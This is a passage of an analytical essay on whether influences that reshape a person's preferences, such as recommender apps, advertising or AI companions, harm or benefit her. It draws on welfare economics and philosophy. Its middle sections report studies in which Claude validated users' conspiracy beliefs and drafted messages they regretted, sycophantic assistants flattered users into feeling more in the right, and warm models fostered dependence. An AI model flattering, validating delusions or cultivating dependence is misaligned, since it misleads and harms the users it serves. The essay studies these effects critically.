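They use "values" to mean lasting principles that guide someone across many situations, not shallower preferences. In their example, a man is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince him that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure him, without his noticing, into thinking that economic needs should come before the environment. Or it might draft a public comment for him that doesn't express what he thinks. Only the second case, the pressure on his values, resembles what happened to Anna.

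Since a transcript rarely reveals a person's values, the team mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, or whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to one of these outcomes. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In a severe case, the assistant might confirm a delusion, or the user might let it make moral judgments or many decisions for her. About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent) had severe potential for distorted beliefs. According to Anthropic, the rate was about 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe potential was far more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at roughly 8 per cent.

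Sharma and colleagues examined another 563,612 conversations, from October 2024 to November 2025, that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Overall, 79.8 per cent received a thumbs up. The rate was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential, whether the potential concerned beliefs, value judgments or actions.

The team also looked for signs that the potential had become real. In 0.048 per cent of the December conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief. Some came to believe in elaborate conspiracies that Claude had validated, then ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators. Most users in this group still held the belief when the conversation ended, and among rated conversations, these also scored above average. In 0.018 per cent, users had acted against their own values. Typically they sent a partner or relative a message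 that Claude had drafted, then regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". Ratings for this group were well below average.

These two groups show when later approval can be trusted. The people who sent the messages still judged the result by their own values, so their regret is good evidence that something went wrong. The conspiracy believers approved because they were mistaken. A man who leaves his wife because he thinks she is spying on him presumably still wants a loyal wife, and we can judge by that preference that he is worse off. Neither group's harm depended on a change in basic preferences.

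Sharma and colleagues found no evidence in the December conversations that Claude had actually distorted anyone's value judgments. They do report below-average approval for such cases in the rated set, so their classifier evidently flagged some there. They warn that the December result doesn't show that no distortion occurred, because their method could detect a distortion of values only if the user recognized it in the same conversation. The method would therefore miss a person who was content with her new values, which is the case that makes the later standard controversial.

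A single transcript also doesn't show what the user wanted a month earlier, what she would have come to want without the assistant, or how she feels about the outcome a year later. The ratings come only from users who chose to give one, apply to the whole conversation, and don't show how those users would have rated a different reply. A thumbs up also records a preference held very soon after the influence. Someone may give one for a well-written message to her sister and regret sending it as soon as the sister replies.

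### Sycophantic assistants

Experiments can supply some of what transcripts lack, because the researcher decides who gets which influence. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied assistants that too readily agree with or flatter their users. They first found that 11 leading models affirmed what users had done 49 per cent more often, on average, than people did. The models also sided with the writer in 51 per cent of 2,000 posts from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

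In the most realistic of the three experiments, 800 people in the United States each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI assistant over eight turns. Some had a sycophantic assistant, which endorsed what they had done, and the rest had one that did not. On scales from 1 to 7, those with the sycophantic assistant rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies about 9 per cent higher in quality and said they were 13 per cent more likely to use it again. The other two experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's dilemma, produced larger effects on both judgments. In one of them, participants who believed the reply came from an AI trusted its source less than those who believed it came from a person, but the reply influenced them just as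 much.

People preferred the assistant that made them less likely to mend a quarrel, which is good evidence that ratings taken straight after a conversation are a poor guide to whether the advice was sound. Participants often described the sycophantic assistant as "objective" or "fair", so they approved of it partly for a quality it didn't have.

It is less clear whether the sycophancy left participants worse off. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The non-sycophantic assistant criticized what people had done, so some of the difference may come from that criticism making them more apologetic than they would have been without advice. Some participants may also have been better off avoiding the people they had quarreled with. Feeling more in the right is also mainly a change of belief. If a participant still wants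 to keep her friend but wrongly thinks she has nothing to apologize for, we can judge the advice by her wish to keep the friend, which the advice didn't change.

Developers can reduce sycophancy. Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 9 per cent of chats in which people asked Claude for guidance, and in 25 per cent of those about relationships. After Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on examples of the situations that caused this behaviour, its rate in relationship guidance was half that of Opus 4.6.

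### Wanting a companion more and liking it less

Eight turns are too few to change much of what a person wants from life. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, followed people for four weeks. They found a pattern in the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, that made its replies more personal and affectionate. They added or subtracted this pattern in different amounts to make five versions, from cold and formal to intensely warm. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. Some discussed personal and emotional matters, and others discussed politics. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

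Psychologists distinguish *liking* an experience, the pleasure of having it, from *wanting* it, the drive to seek it out. The two usually rise and fall together, but in addiction they can diverge. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by how engaging and likeable participants found the model after each session, and wanting mainly by how sad they felt each week when the conversations ended. On a 100-point scale, participants found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones at the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Sadness at parting grew over the month, and grew faster with the warm versions. People who had used a warm version also expressed a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future, by 5.83 points, whereas a single conversation had no such effect a month later.

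The team also sorted participants by how each person's scores changed. For 45.2 per cent, liking and wanting both rose, and for 18.1 per cent both fell. Another 13.8 per cent liked the model more without wanting it more, and 23.0 per cent wanted it more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a signal of dependency. Chance alone could put a good many people in each of these four groups, so the comparison between the randomized groups is better evidence. For every 23 people given a warm version rather than a cold one, about one more showed the dependency pattern. When warmth was combined with emotional conversation, as it usually is in a companion app, there was about one more for every 11 people.

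None of this noticeably changed people's scores on standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, loneliness and well-being. The warm versions lifted people's mood slightly after a conversation, but this effect faded over the weeks. People who talked about emotional matters ended the month in slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than those who talked about politics. Kirk and colleagues think this may reflect a lost opportunity rather than direct harm. The participants were ordinary adults on a short daily schedule, so the result doesn't rule out serious harm to lonelier people who talk with a companion for hours.

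A month with a warm model changed what people intended to seek afterwards, which is the most important finding for the later standard. It comes close to experimental evidence of self-confirming influence. But people's basic preferences may not have changed, because the warm versions also made participants see the AI as more of a friend and made them more likely to believe that AI systems are conscious. Someone who wants to spend more time with a companion because she now thinks it has feelings may have changed her beliefs about the companion rather than her basic preferences.

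Because people can want something without liking it, it can also be unclear what a person's later preferences are. Suppose Joan misses her AI companion more each month but enjoys it less. If her preference is whatever she would choose, she prefers to keep it, and the company can point to her loyalty. If her preference is what genuinely attracts her, in Heathwood's sense, her declining enjoyment suggests that she is losing the preference even though she keeps opening the app.

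## Using both sets of preferences: agreement and weighing

Joan's companion would be easier to judge if her earlier and later preferences agreed about it. If she were worse off by both what she wanted before she met it and what she wants now, we could say it had harmed her without deciding which preferences count. This suggests a cautious rule that an influence harms a person if it leaves her worse off by both sets of preferences, and benefits her if it leaves her better off by both. The rule doesn't settle cases where the two sets disagree.

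A pure change of basic preferences is never a benefit by the earlier preferences or a harm by the later ones, so it is neither under this rule. The rule therefore doesn't settle the cases of Anna's year, the sect that abducted the doctor, or a school that gives a child a taste for Trollope.

The rule is more useful when the influence also affects something the person cared about all along, such as money. Suppose the app starts charging for videos once Anna has become fond of them. She would rather have the same videos for free by both her old and her new preferences, so the fee harms her, whatever we think about the change in her tastes.

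### Advertising that changes tastes

Advertising can raise prices in a similar way. In *Advertising and Welfare* (1976; journal version 1978), Dixit and Norman concluded that firms advertise too much when their advertising changes buyers' tastes, even if we count the firms' profits as part of welfare and judge by the tastes that the advertising created. The argument is simplest for a monopolist.

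It uses one fixed set of tastes at a time. Let B(x) be what x units are worth to buyers, in money, by those tastes. Let p be the price, c the cost of making a unit, and a the spending on advertising. Then

- welfare is W = B(x) − c·x − a;
- profit is Π = p·x − c·x − a.

Welfare is therefore profit plus the buyers' own gain: W = Π + B(x) − p·x. If the firm advertises slightly more, welfare changes by

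dW = dΠ + (B′(x) − p)·dx − x·dp,

where B′(x) is the worth of one more unit. Buyers keep buying until one more unit is worth only its price. By the tastes they have just before the increase, B′(x) = p, so the middle term disappears:

dW = dΠ − x·dp.

When a firm has chosen its advertising to maximize profit, a small change in advertising makes almost no difference to that profit. So dΠ is zero, and dW = −x·dp. If the extra advertising raises the price, it lowers welfare, and a little less of it would have been better.

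The same formula holds if we judge by the later tastes. A small increase in advertising changes tastes only slightly, so B′(x) differs only slightly from p, and multiplying that difference by the small change in quantity gives a negligible number. The loss x·dp is much larger, because buyers pay the higher price on everything they were already buying. If we instead judge by the tastes buyers had before any advertising, the case against the increase is even stronger, since by those tastes the last units they buy are not worth the price.

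Suppose a music service has a hundred possible subscribers, and serving one more costs nothing. The most each would pay is spread evenly between nothing and £10 a month. The service earns most by charging £5, which fifty people pay. It then spends £20 a month on advertising that makes everyone willing to pay a tenth more. Its best price is now £5.50, and the same fifty people subscribe. Revenue rises from £250 to £275, so profit rises by £5 after paying for the advertising. The subscribers pay £25 more in total for the same service, so they are worse off by both their old tastes and their new ones. Subtracting their £25 loss from the £5 gain in profit, total welfare falls by £20 a month.

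In *Advertising, Welfare Economics and Ethics*, Steedman finds the same kind of agreement in a model of barter. Two groups trade goods from a fixed total, and one uses up some of its goods on advertising to get a better rate of exchange. If that group still ends up with more of everything, the other must end up with less of everything, and so is worse off by any ordinary preferences. In one version, the losing group is worse off, by its earlier tastes, than if it had never traded.

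### Objections to the advertising result

Advertising doesn't always raise prices. *The Economic Analysis of Advertising* (Bagwell, 2007) surveys the evidence, including Lee Benham's study of eyeglass prices in the 1960s. Benham found that eyeglasses cost substantially more in American states that banned all advertising for them than in states with no restrictions. Where advertising lowers the price, x·dp is negative and buyers gain by both sets of tastes.

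The method also leaves out a possible gain to existing subscribers. In the music example, they valued their fifty subscriptions at £375 a month before the advertising and £412.50 afterwards. Dixit and Norman ignore this rise of £37.50 because they value both situations by the same tastes. If we count it, the subscribers gain £12.50 even after paying the higher price. The economists Franklin Fisher and John McGowan pointed out that such a gain can be real, because advertising may give a product prestige. This is convincing if other people now admire the subscribers, who presumably wanted admiration all along. But if the subscribers simply want the same music more, counting the £37.50 means adopting the own-time standard, which rewards anyone who can strengthen a desire. Bagwell reports that Dixit and Norman acknowledge the omission and require the same standard before and after. Their requirement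 seems right for changes of taste that bring the buyer nothing new.

In *Advertising and Welfare*, a comment on Dixit and Norman's article, Shapiro (1980) objects that their result fails when there is more than one consumer. Dixit and Norman assume that goods were already going to the people who value them most by the later tastes. Suppose there is one concert ticket, worth £10 to Ben and £4 to Cara, and Ben buys it. An advertising campaign then lowers its value to £5 for Ben and raises it to £11 for Cara, who buys it instead. Moving the ticket from Ben to Cara is a gain of £6 by the later tastes but a loss of £6 by the earlier ones.

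Dixit and Norman's argument survives this objection if the advertising changes everybody slightly, because the people who change places are then nearly indifferent about the ticket and it hardly matters which of them has it. The argument fails if the advertising changes a few people a lot, as it did Ben and Cara. The agreement Dixit and Norman found is therefore a reliable guide only when the influence is weak, unlike that of a year of videos.

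### Improvements that never run in a circle

A year of videos, however, changes what a person wants in many small steps, and we might try to judge each step separately. The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker has worked out a theory of this kind. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013), he compares changing preferences to a measuring rod whose length depends on the table it measures. He argues that such a rod could still be useful if we knew how its length changes.

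He assumes that preferences are adaptive in his own sense, meaning that they lean towards what a person already has. More exactly, for any two options A and B, if someone accustomed to A prefers B, then someone accustomed to B also prefers B. For example, a Berliner who would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris after settling there.

People like this who approve of a change beforehand will also approve of it afterwards. If Anna regretted the change, still preferring the cello after getting used to videos, she must also have preferred it when she was used to the cello, so she would be worse off by both sets of preferences. The two sets can disagree only as they do in her actual case, where she would have objected beforehand but approves afterwards.

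Von Weizsäcker's proposal for such cases is to look for a series of smaller steps from one option to the other, each of them an improvement by the preferences the person has when she takes it. If improvements lead from A to B but never from B to A, there is a sense in which B is superior. This works only if improvements can't lead back to where they started. With two options they can't, because anyone who moves from A to B and gets used to B will still prefer it to A. With three they can, as his own example shows:

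| Used to | Likes best | Second | Least |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | C |
| B | C | B | A |
| C | A | C | B |

These preferences all meet his definition. Yet someone can move from A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A, and each move is an improvement when she makes it.

His first theorem rules out such circles under three further conditions. Preferences must vary continuously, people must always prefer more of everything, and there are limits on how indifference curves, which join the combinations a person likes equally, may cross when her preferences change. The theorem applies to quantities that can vary smoothly, such as hours of music, not to separate items like A, B and C.

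An easier version of the proof shows why circles don't occur. Write U(B; A) for the worth of B to someone used to A, and suppose that people like each thing best once they are used to it. If someone improves her situation by moving from A to B and then to C,

U(A; A) < U(B; A) ≤ U(B; B) < U(C; B) ≤ U(C; C).

The "<" signs hold because each move is an improvement, and the "≤" signs hold because she then gets used to what she has. The worth of her situation keeps rising, so she can't return to where she began. This version compares how much the same thing is worth under different preferences, but the full theorem uses only rankings. In *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2005) denies that utilities under different preferences are comparable.

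A second theorem gives the stable ranking. Suppose that no series of improvements leads back to where it started, and that what a person eventually chooses on a given budget doesn't depend on her initial tastes. Then there is a function V, the same whatever she is used to, such that V(B) is greater than V(A) exactly when a series of improvements leads from A to B. V can rank options even when nobody wants to swap one for another. Von Weizsäcker suggests that the British, the Germans and the Swiss each strongly prefer their own way of financing health care, though the three systems probably differ in V.

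To treat this as a ranking of welfare, he adds an "Improvement Axiom", which says that people would rather go through a series of improvements than stay where they are, even if they know their tastes will change along the way. He considers this a weak assumption, and it is plausible for someone whose income is rising. But the doctor would surely have stayed at home if she had known that a series of pleasant weekends would lead her into the sect, however much she would have enjoyed the first one.

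### A circle of improvements, and who might create one

If preferences lean towards novelty, two options are enough for a circle. Suppose Joan's companion app offers a gentle personality and a sarcastic one, and she always prefers the one she isn't used to:

| Joan is used to | Worth of gentle | Worth of sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 4 | 6 |
| Sarcastic | 6 | 4 |

She switches from gentle to sarcastic, gets used to it, and switches back. She prefers each switch when she makes it, but two switches return her to where she started. If the app charges £1 a switch and she thinks that worth paying, after ten switches she is back with the original personality and has £10 less. She is worse off by either set of preferences, unless she enjoys variety for its own sake. We can detect this with the agreement rule only if we judge the ten switches together. If we judge them separately, she approves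 of each one beforehand and may regret it afterwards, so the rule doesn't settle whether it harmed her.

To show that his condition fits real people, von Weizsäcker points to studies of consumer demand, which find that people who have consumed more of something tend to want more of it later. This is good evidence about ordinary goods. But in his model a person's preferences change only in response to her own consumption, and by a fixed rule. He leaves the influence of other people mostly to later work. An AI system can also change what Joan wants by talking with her. If the company earns money from each switch, it has a reason to make her tire of whichever personality she has, and so to create the preferences that his condition excludes.

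A recommender that earns money from viewing time has the opposite incentive. It does well if people grow fonder of what they already watch, which satisfies the condition and produces cases like Anna's. Her two sets of preferences each favour what she is used to, so we have to use V to rank the cello and videos. If her scores of 10 and 8 were comparable, the chain of inequalities above would imply that no series of improvements could have led her from the cello to videos, because the scores would have had to rise. The app must then have changed her in some other way. But if we follow von Weizsäcker and reject the comparison, the ranking depends on which steps she would welcome. Videos rank higher if she welcomed each extra half-hour of clips and each missed rehearsal at the time, and no series of welcome steps leads back. A system that picks every clip can do a great deal to make each step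 welcome, so it can influence the ranking by which we would judge it.

Von Weizsäcker accepts this sort of influence in markets and praises "preference entrepreneurs", who launch products that most people would have rejected beforehand but approve of once they have them. He gives Steve Jobs as an example of someone who anticipated how tastes would change. Anna's app is such a product. Dold (2023), in *Endogenous preferences*, objects that von Weizsäcker relies too much on competition among influences and neglects people's own capacity to reflect on their preferences. That objection seems right about Anna. A second video app might compete for her evenings without prompting her to ask whether she wants to spend them on videos.

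### Averaging over past, present and future selves

The agreement rule can also mislead when a person's preferences before and after a change do agree. Pettigrew imagines a man who is deciding whether to adopt a child. He values life as a parent at 128 and a child-free life at 120. If he adopts, he will become much less satisfied with either, valuing life as a parent at 12 and a child-free life at 8. He would prefer being a parent both before and after adopting, so the agreement rule counts adoption as a benefit. But he would be giving up a life he would have continued to value at 120 for one he would value at 12. Pettigrew thinks the man would do better to stay child-free and live with a slight regret, and that nobody should nudge him into adopting.

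His solution starts from the idea that a person is a series of selves, some of whom have different values. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, compares the selves who face a temptation at different times to artisans who each make one part of an elaborate clock. The self who has to decide now is deciding for all of them, so it should use an average of their values. With only two selves to consider, and weight w on the earlier one,

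value of a life = w × (its value to the earlier self) + (1 − w) × (its value to the later self who would live it).

Suppose the man gives his present self three times as much weight as his future self. Life as a parent then gets ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99. He would value the child-free life at 120 throughout, so it gets 120, and he should not adopt.

Pettigrew uses these averages to repair the as-judged-by-themselves test, which Paul and Sunstein found indeterminate for life-changing decisions. A nudge is legitimate, on his proposal, only if the person's averaged values favour it both before and after. The repaired test still permits some nudges that go against what a person now wants. Recall the man who prefers to stay child-free but would come to love life as a parent. Pettigrew gives him these values:

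| | Child-free | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 12 | 8 |
| After adopting | 4 | 128 |

With the same weights, life as a parent gets ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, against 12 for the child-free life. A government could therefore legitimately nudge him to adopt. The result would reverse only if he gave his present self about 97 per cent of the weight.

### The weighted verdict on Anna's year

There are two ways to apply weights to Anna's year. We can weigh the two verdicts, −6 by her earlier preferences and +5 by her later ones. With weight w on the earlier preferences, the result is

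−6w + 5(1 − w) = 5 − 11w,

which is a benefit if w is less than 5/11, or about 0.45, and a harm if w is greater. With equal weights, it is a harm of 0.5.

Or we can follow Pettigrew and average over the selves in each life before comparing the lives. Without the app, Anna would have valued her evenings with the cello at 10 throughout. With it, her earlier self values the video evenings at 4 and her later self values them at 8. If the earlier self has weight w, the average is 4w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 4w. Subtracting the value of the life without the app gives −2 − 4w.

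| Weight on the earlier preferences | Weighing the verdicts | Pettigrew's method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5 | −2 |
| ¼ | +2.25 | −3 |
| ½ | −0.5 | −4 |
| ¾ | −3.25 | −5 |
| 1 | −6 | −6 |

By Pettigrew's method, the app harmed Anna whatever weights we choose. The results differ because weighing the verdicts includes the score of 3 that Anna now gives the cello. Pettigrew's method leaves that score out, because the Anna who would have gone on playing would never have given it. This seems better, because a score from someone who would never have lived the life with the cello tells us little about how good that life would have been.

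Pettigrew's method also makes it less important who sets the weights. Suppose each self gives three-quarters of the weight to herself. If we weigh the verdicts, Anna before the app gets −3.25 and Anna after it gets +2.25, so they disagree about the weights just as they disagreed about the cello. With his method they get −5 and −3, both negative, so both can agree that the app harmed her.

Pettigrew limits how the person making a decision may weigh her past, present and future selves. He thinks she should normally give every self some weight, unless she finds its values morally abhorrent. Someone who now thinks it is wrong to eat meat, for example, may ignore her past self's desire for it. The person deciding may also owe extra weight to a past self who made sacrifices for her, as Anna's did by practising scales for years, or to future selves who have most at stake. Beyond that, she may favour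 the selves she identifies with, and she doesn't have to adopt the weights they would choose. This is reasonable advice for someone making a decision, but an outsider judging whether the app harmed Anna is not one of her selves, and these permissions don't settle which weights he should use.

### Comparing strengths of desire across time

Both methods also need a common scale for Anna's earlier and later desires. If we again multiply her later scores by 1.5, weighing the verdicts gives 7.5 − 13.5w instead of 5 − 11w. At equal weights, a harm of 0.5 becomes a benefit of 0.75. Pettigrew's method now gives 2 − 8w, which is a benefit if w is below ¼. So giving the two selves equal weight has no meaning until we know how their scales compare.

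Pettigrew assumes such a scale in *Nudging for changing selves* without arguing for it there. He does consider a related worry, that Kenneth Arrow's theorem applies to combining the values of many selves. Arrow proved that no method of combining people's rankings can meet a few modest requirements at once. Pettigrew replies that the theorem applies to rankings, whereas his utilities also measure how strongly each self wants things. But this extra information helps only if we can compare one self's strength of desire with another's, which von Weizsäcker denies.

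One way to defend the comparison is to find things whose importance to Anna didn't change. Suppose her eagerness for her sister's visits and her dread of the dentist have always stayed the same. These could serve as two fixed points, as freezing and boiling water do for a thermometer. If an evening with the cello used to matter as much to her as a visit from her sister, and an evening of videos now matters a little less than a visit, that supports scores like 10 and 8. The method works only if the visits matter as much as they ever did, which her ranking alone can't prove. It also fails for the doctor, since the sect changed how much everything matters to her.

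For most people, though, most things stay roughly the same, and rough comparisons seem possible. Someone can remember wanting to be a poet more than he has wanted anything since. Such evidence is enough to judge the reluctant father's fall from 120 to 12, but probably not enough to tell whether Anna's evenings fell from 10 to 8 or rose from 10 to 12.

### Intense and lasting desires

Even with a perfect scale, an influencer could improve the verdict by creating a stronger desire, as under the own-time standard. If we use Pettigrew's method and give Anna's earlier self half the weight, the app's effect becomes a benefit once it makes her want videos so much that an evening of them is worth more than 16 to her, since ½ × 4 + ½ × 16 = 10. If her earlier self has three-quarters of the weight, the figure is 28. The more weight the earlier self has, the stronger the desire the influencer must create,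 but a strong enough desire will outweigh everything else as long as the later self has any weight. The legitimate nudge towards adoption works in the same way, because the father's new love for his child is worth 128 to him.

Lasting desires can have a similar effect. Pettigrew allows a person to divide the weight as equally as possible among her selves. Suppose we count one self for each adult year, and Anna had been an adult for twelve years when she installed the app. If we weigh the verdicts, w falls below 5/11 in the fifteenth year after she installed it, and the app then counts as a benefit instead of a harm, though her evenings are the same as in the first year. Pettigrew's method avoids this reversal with Anna's actual scores, but the harm still shrinks from nearly 6 towards 2 the longer her new tastes last.

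Pettigrew replies that a person may give little weight to a future self whose values seem alien to her, so the doctor could largely ignore the self who is content to scrub floors. If she finds the sect's values abhorrent, she may ignore that self altogether. These replies help with sudden and repellent changes, but they help less with Anna, who would have thought her future self lazy rather than abhorrent and might easily have recognized herself in the woman she would be a month later.

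Pettigrew also has a reply that does not depend on the numbers. Suppose a man has not yet decided how much weight to give his future selves, but would have decided to stay child-free. Pettigrew thinks it would be wrong for the government to nudge him into parenthood, even if he would endorse his new values on reflection. He compares this to party propaganda in schools, and suggests that the objection may apply to any actor with very significant power over someone's life. A company that chooses what a person watches every evening could be one. This is a strong reason for the company not to reshape her tastes, but it concerns the abuse of power. A sufficiently intense new desire would still make her better off when the preferences are weighed and summed.

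Finally, Pettigrew holds that before nudging people towards a life that will change their values, a government must find out what weights they give their various selves, using what they say and how they have chosen in the past. Governments would find this high standard of evidence difficult to meet. An AI assistant that has talked with someone every day for a year might find it much easier, but by then it may also have influenced the weights.

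## Idealized preferences

Pettigrew's averages include each self's values even when they rest on ignorance or haste. We could instead ask what Anna would want if she knew the facts and thought clearly, and judge her year by these *idealized preferences*. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. Getting her wish would not benefit her, and a preference theorist can explain why by pointing to what she would want if she knew.

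Idealization would answer the circularity argument if Anna's earlier and later preferences led to the same idealized preferences. We would then have a single ranking of her two lives, and the app would not have produced it.

### Brandt, Railton and Yudkowsky

Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), proposed a test for individual desires. In this test, a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as she can and at times when they could affect what she wants. Brandt called this "cognitive psychotherapy", and he counted a desire as rational if it would survive the process or result from it. He wanted only the facts to change the person's desires, so he excluded evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and the prestige of whoever presents the facts.

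Anna might picture how little she remembers of last night's clips, how the quartet sounded on a good evening, and how tired she was after rehearsals. If her liking for videos faded, it would fail Brandt's test. But vivid facts can change a desire without showing anything wrong with it. If Anna repeatedly watched a film of a surgeon repairing a cellist's tendon, she might never want to play again, even though her own hands are healthy. Brandt counted a fact as relevant if thinking about it would affect the desire, so he could not easily exclude the film.

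In Peter Railton's version, from his article "Moral Realism" (1986), the idealized self acts as an adviser. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes his definition. An actual person, A, becomes A+ when he is given unlimited powers of thought and imagination and full knowledge of his own psychology, history and circumstances. A's good is what A+ "would want his non-idealized self A to want" if A+ were in A's actual situation. Railton uses advice because A+'s own wants would be a poor guide to A's good. For example, Anna might need a music teacher even though a version of her who knew everything would have no use for one.

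Shemmer (2011) argues in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* that A+ can't reasonably want A to have a desire unless A could rationally acquire it. This limits the advice to what A+ could reliably convey, which keeps the adviser close to the actual person. It also seems to give the app some influence over the advice. If a year of clips has left Anna unable to understand what was good about the quartet, her adviser may no longer be able to recommend it.

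Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed an idealization of this kind as the initial goal for an extremely powerful AI. He starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for A, but Yudkowsky says that his *volition* is for B. On harder questions, the AI would have to work out how people's wishes would develop under several conditions:

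- They know more and think faster.
- They are more like the people they wish they were. Fred wants to kill Steve because he hates him, but he also hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If that Fred would be horrified by the murder, it is not part of Fred's volition.
- They have "grown up farther together", so the AI predicts how they would develop in each other's company rather than alone.
- Their wishes cohere. The AI acts on what humankind would strongly agree about, and has less influence where people would disagree.
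- They would want their wishes extrapolated and interpreted in this way.

The proposal concerns what humankind would want, so it does not directly measure one person's welfare. Applied to Anna alone, it would change her character as well as her knowledge, which makes it more ambitious than Brandt's test. Yudkowsky uses *distance* to mean how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as she is now. He thinks someone helping a friend should not go beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of running other people's lives. He uses *muddle* for wishes that contradict themselves, as when someone will want a banana only if he doesn't get one. Anna has the opposite problem, since she would be content with either kind of evening once she was used to it.

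### Why preferences should need correcting

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), Enoch questions whether a preference theorist has any reason to idealize. His argument, which Sobel discusses, compares preferences to a watch's readings. We check a watch's battery because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading *made* it three o'clock, any reading would be correct, and a new battery would not make the watch more accurate. Similarly, if wanting something makes it good for Anna, she cannot be wrong about what to want. People who correct her preferences seem to assume that some lives are better for her whatever she wants.

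Sobel replies that idealization gives a person a more accurate idea of what she is choosing. Someone who wants to find her favourite ice cream might clean her palate between samples and vary their order, so that the toothpaste she used that morning doesn't spoil the first one. She can do this without believing that one flavour is best regardless of her tastes. *On the limits of idealized values* gives another good example in Alfred, who wants his new puppy, Doggo, to be happy but doesn't know that Doggo is a simple robot with no consciousness. If he knew, he would stop caring about Doggo in that way.

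This seems a good answer to Enoch, but it justifies only a limited kind of correction. Alfred is mistaken about what Doggo is, whereas Anna may know what both kinds of evening are like. If she does, Sobel's reason for idealizing doesn't justify correcting either her old love of the cello or her new preference for videos.

### Whether one adviser could know both lives

Although Sobel defends idealizing, in 1994 he published an argument against versions that require full information. *Against utilitarianism*, by the online writer Gwern, outlines its structure. Applied to Anna, it goes roughly as follows:

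1. To rank Anna's two lives, an adviser must know what each is like for the person living it.
2. A description is not enough. Someone who has never enjoyed music can't learn from a report what a good rehearsal is like, so the adviser has to live both lives.
3. Suppose she lives the life with the app first and remembers it. She then plays the cello as someone who knows what a year of videos is like. The Anna who never installed the app doesn't know this, so the adviser has not experienced that life as Anna would.
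4. Suppose instead that she forgets each life before starting the next, and recovers all her memories at the end. She may then remember preferring the cello in one life and videos in the other, and she needs some way to decide which judgment to trust.

Connie Rosati made a related argument in 1995. Norlin (1995), a review of her article, explains it by comparing a choice of lives with a choice of ice cream. Eating liquorice ice cream rather than peach doesn't change a person's tastes. But someone who decides whether to care about other people's feelings or ignore them is also deciding how sensitive to become. To fully appreciate both lives, an adviser would have to change so completely between them that she would have no stable personality with which to prefer one.

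Rosati also doubts that we would have any reason to follow the adviser. A tactless man's adviser needs empathy to understand how the man's remarks hurt his friends, and may then want him to be kinder. But if the man has no empathy himself, he may not care what this adviser wants. Norlin compares him to someone who hates chocolate and is told that an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of himself would order the pie.

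Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine, but not that one is impossible. He also points out that her arguments apply only to *full* information, and that she might accept an account based on everything a person is capable of knowing. Gwern rejects Sobel's implicit requirement that the adviser never make a mistake, because no way of judging lives could meet it. A reader of Gwern's outline suggests that if well-informed advisers would disagree about which of two lives to recommend, the lives may be incomparable.

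These replies work fairly well for Anna, who has experienced both kinds of evening and has not become a radically different person, so an adviser who remembered both would know enough to be useful. The replies work less well for the doctor in the sect, whose two lives require very different capacities for love and doubt. And if we conclude that someone's two lives cannot be compared, we cannot say whether the influence harmed her.

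Rosati also worries that the full-information theory identifies a person with her current motives and so can't help her decide what kind of person to be. *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, a thesis on her work, replies that a person's ideals are among her motives. If Anna still thinks of herself as a musician, her adviser can take that into account, but the app may have changed her ideals too.

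### Dependence on starting point and order

Even if an adviser can know both lives, we have to decide whether to idealize Anna as she was before the app or as she is after it. Sometimes the choice doesn't matter. Suppose Anna sleeps badly after evenings of video but has never noticed the connection. If she has always cared a lot about sleep, both the earlier and the later Anna might prefer the cello once they knew about the connection. Idealization would then show that the app harmed her and explain why she is still content.

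But suppose she sleeps well and has just stopped caring about playing. The earlier Anna learns how restful video evenings can be, and her scores change from 10 for the cello and 4 for videos to 9 and 5. The later Anna listens to old recordings of the quartet, and her scores change from 3 and 8 to 4 and 7. The app leaves her 4 points worse off each evening by the earlier Anna's idealized preferences, and 3 points better off by the later Anna's. More information has brought the two verdicts closer, but the circularity argument applies to them just as it did to the original −6 and +5.

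The order in which Anna has the experiences can matter too. Sobel's ice-cream taster can clean her palate, but Anna may have no way to undo the effect of a month of rehearsals. Let *d* be the value she puts on an evening with the cello minus the value she puts on an evening of videos. Before the app, *d* was 10 − 4 = 6, and afterwards it is 3 − 8 = −5. Suppose we inform her fully by giving her a month of rehearsals and a month of video evenings. Suppose also that the rehearsals move *d* halfway from its current value to 6, and the videos move it halfway to −5.

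| | Starting from the earlier Anna (*d* = 6) | Starting from the later Anna (*d* = −5) |
|---|---|---|
| Rehearsals, then videos | 0.5 | −2.25 |
| Videos, then rehearsals | 3.25 | 0.5 |

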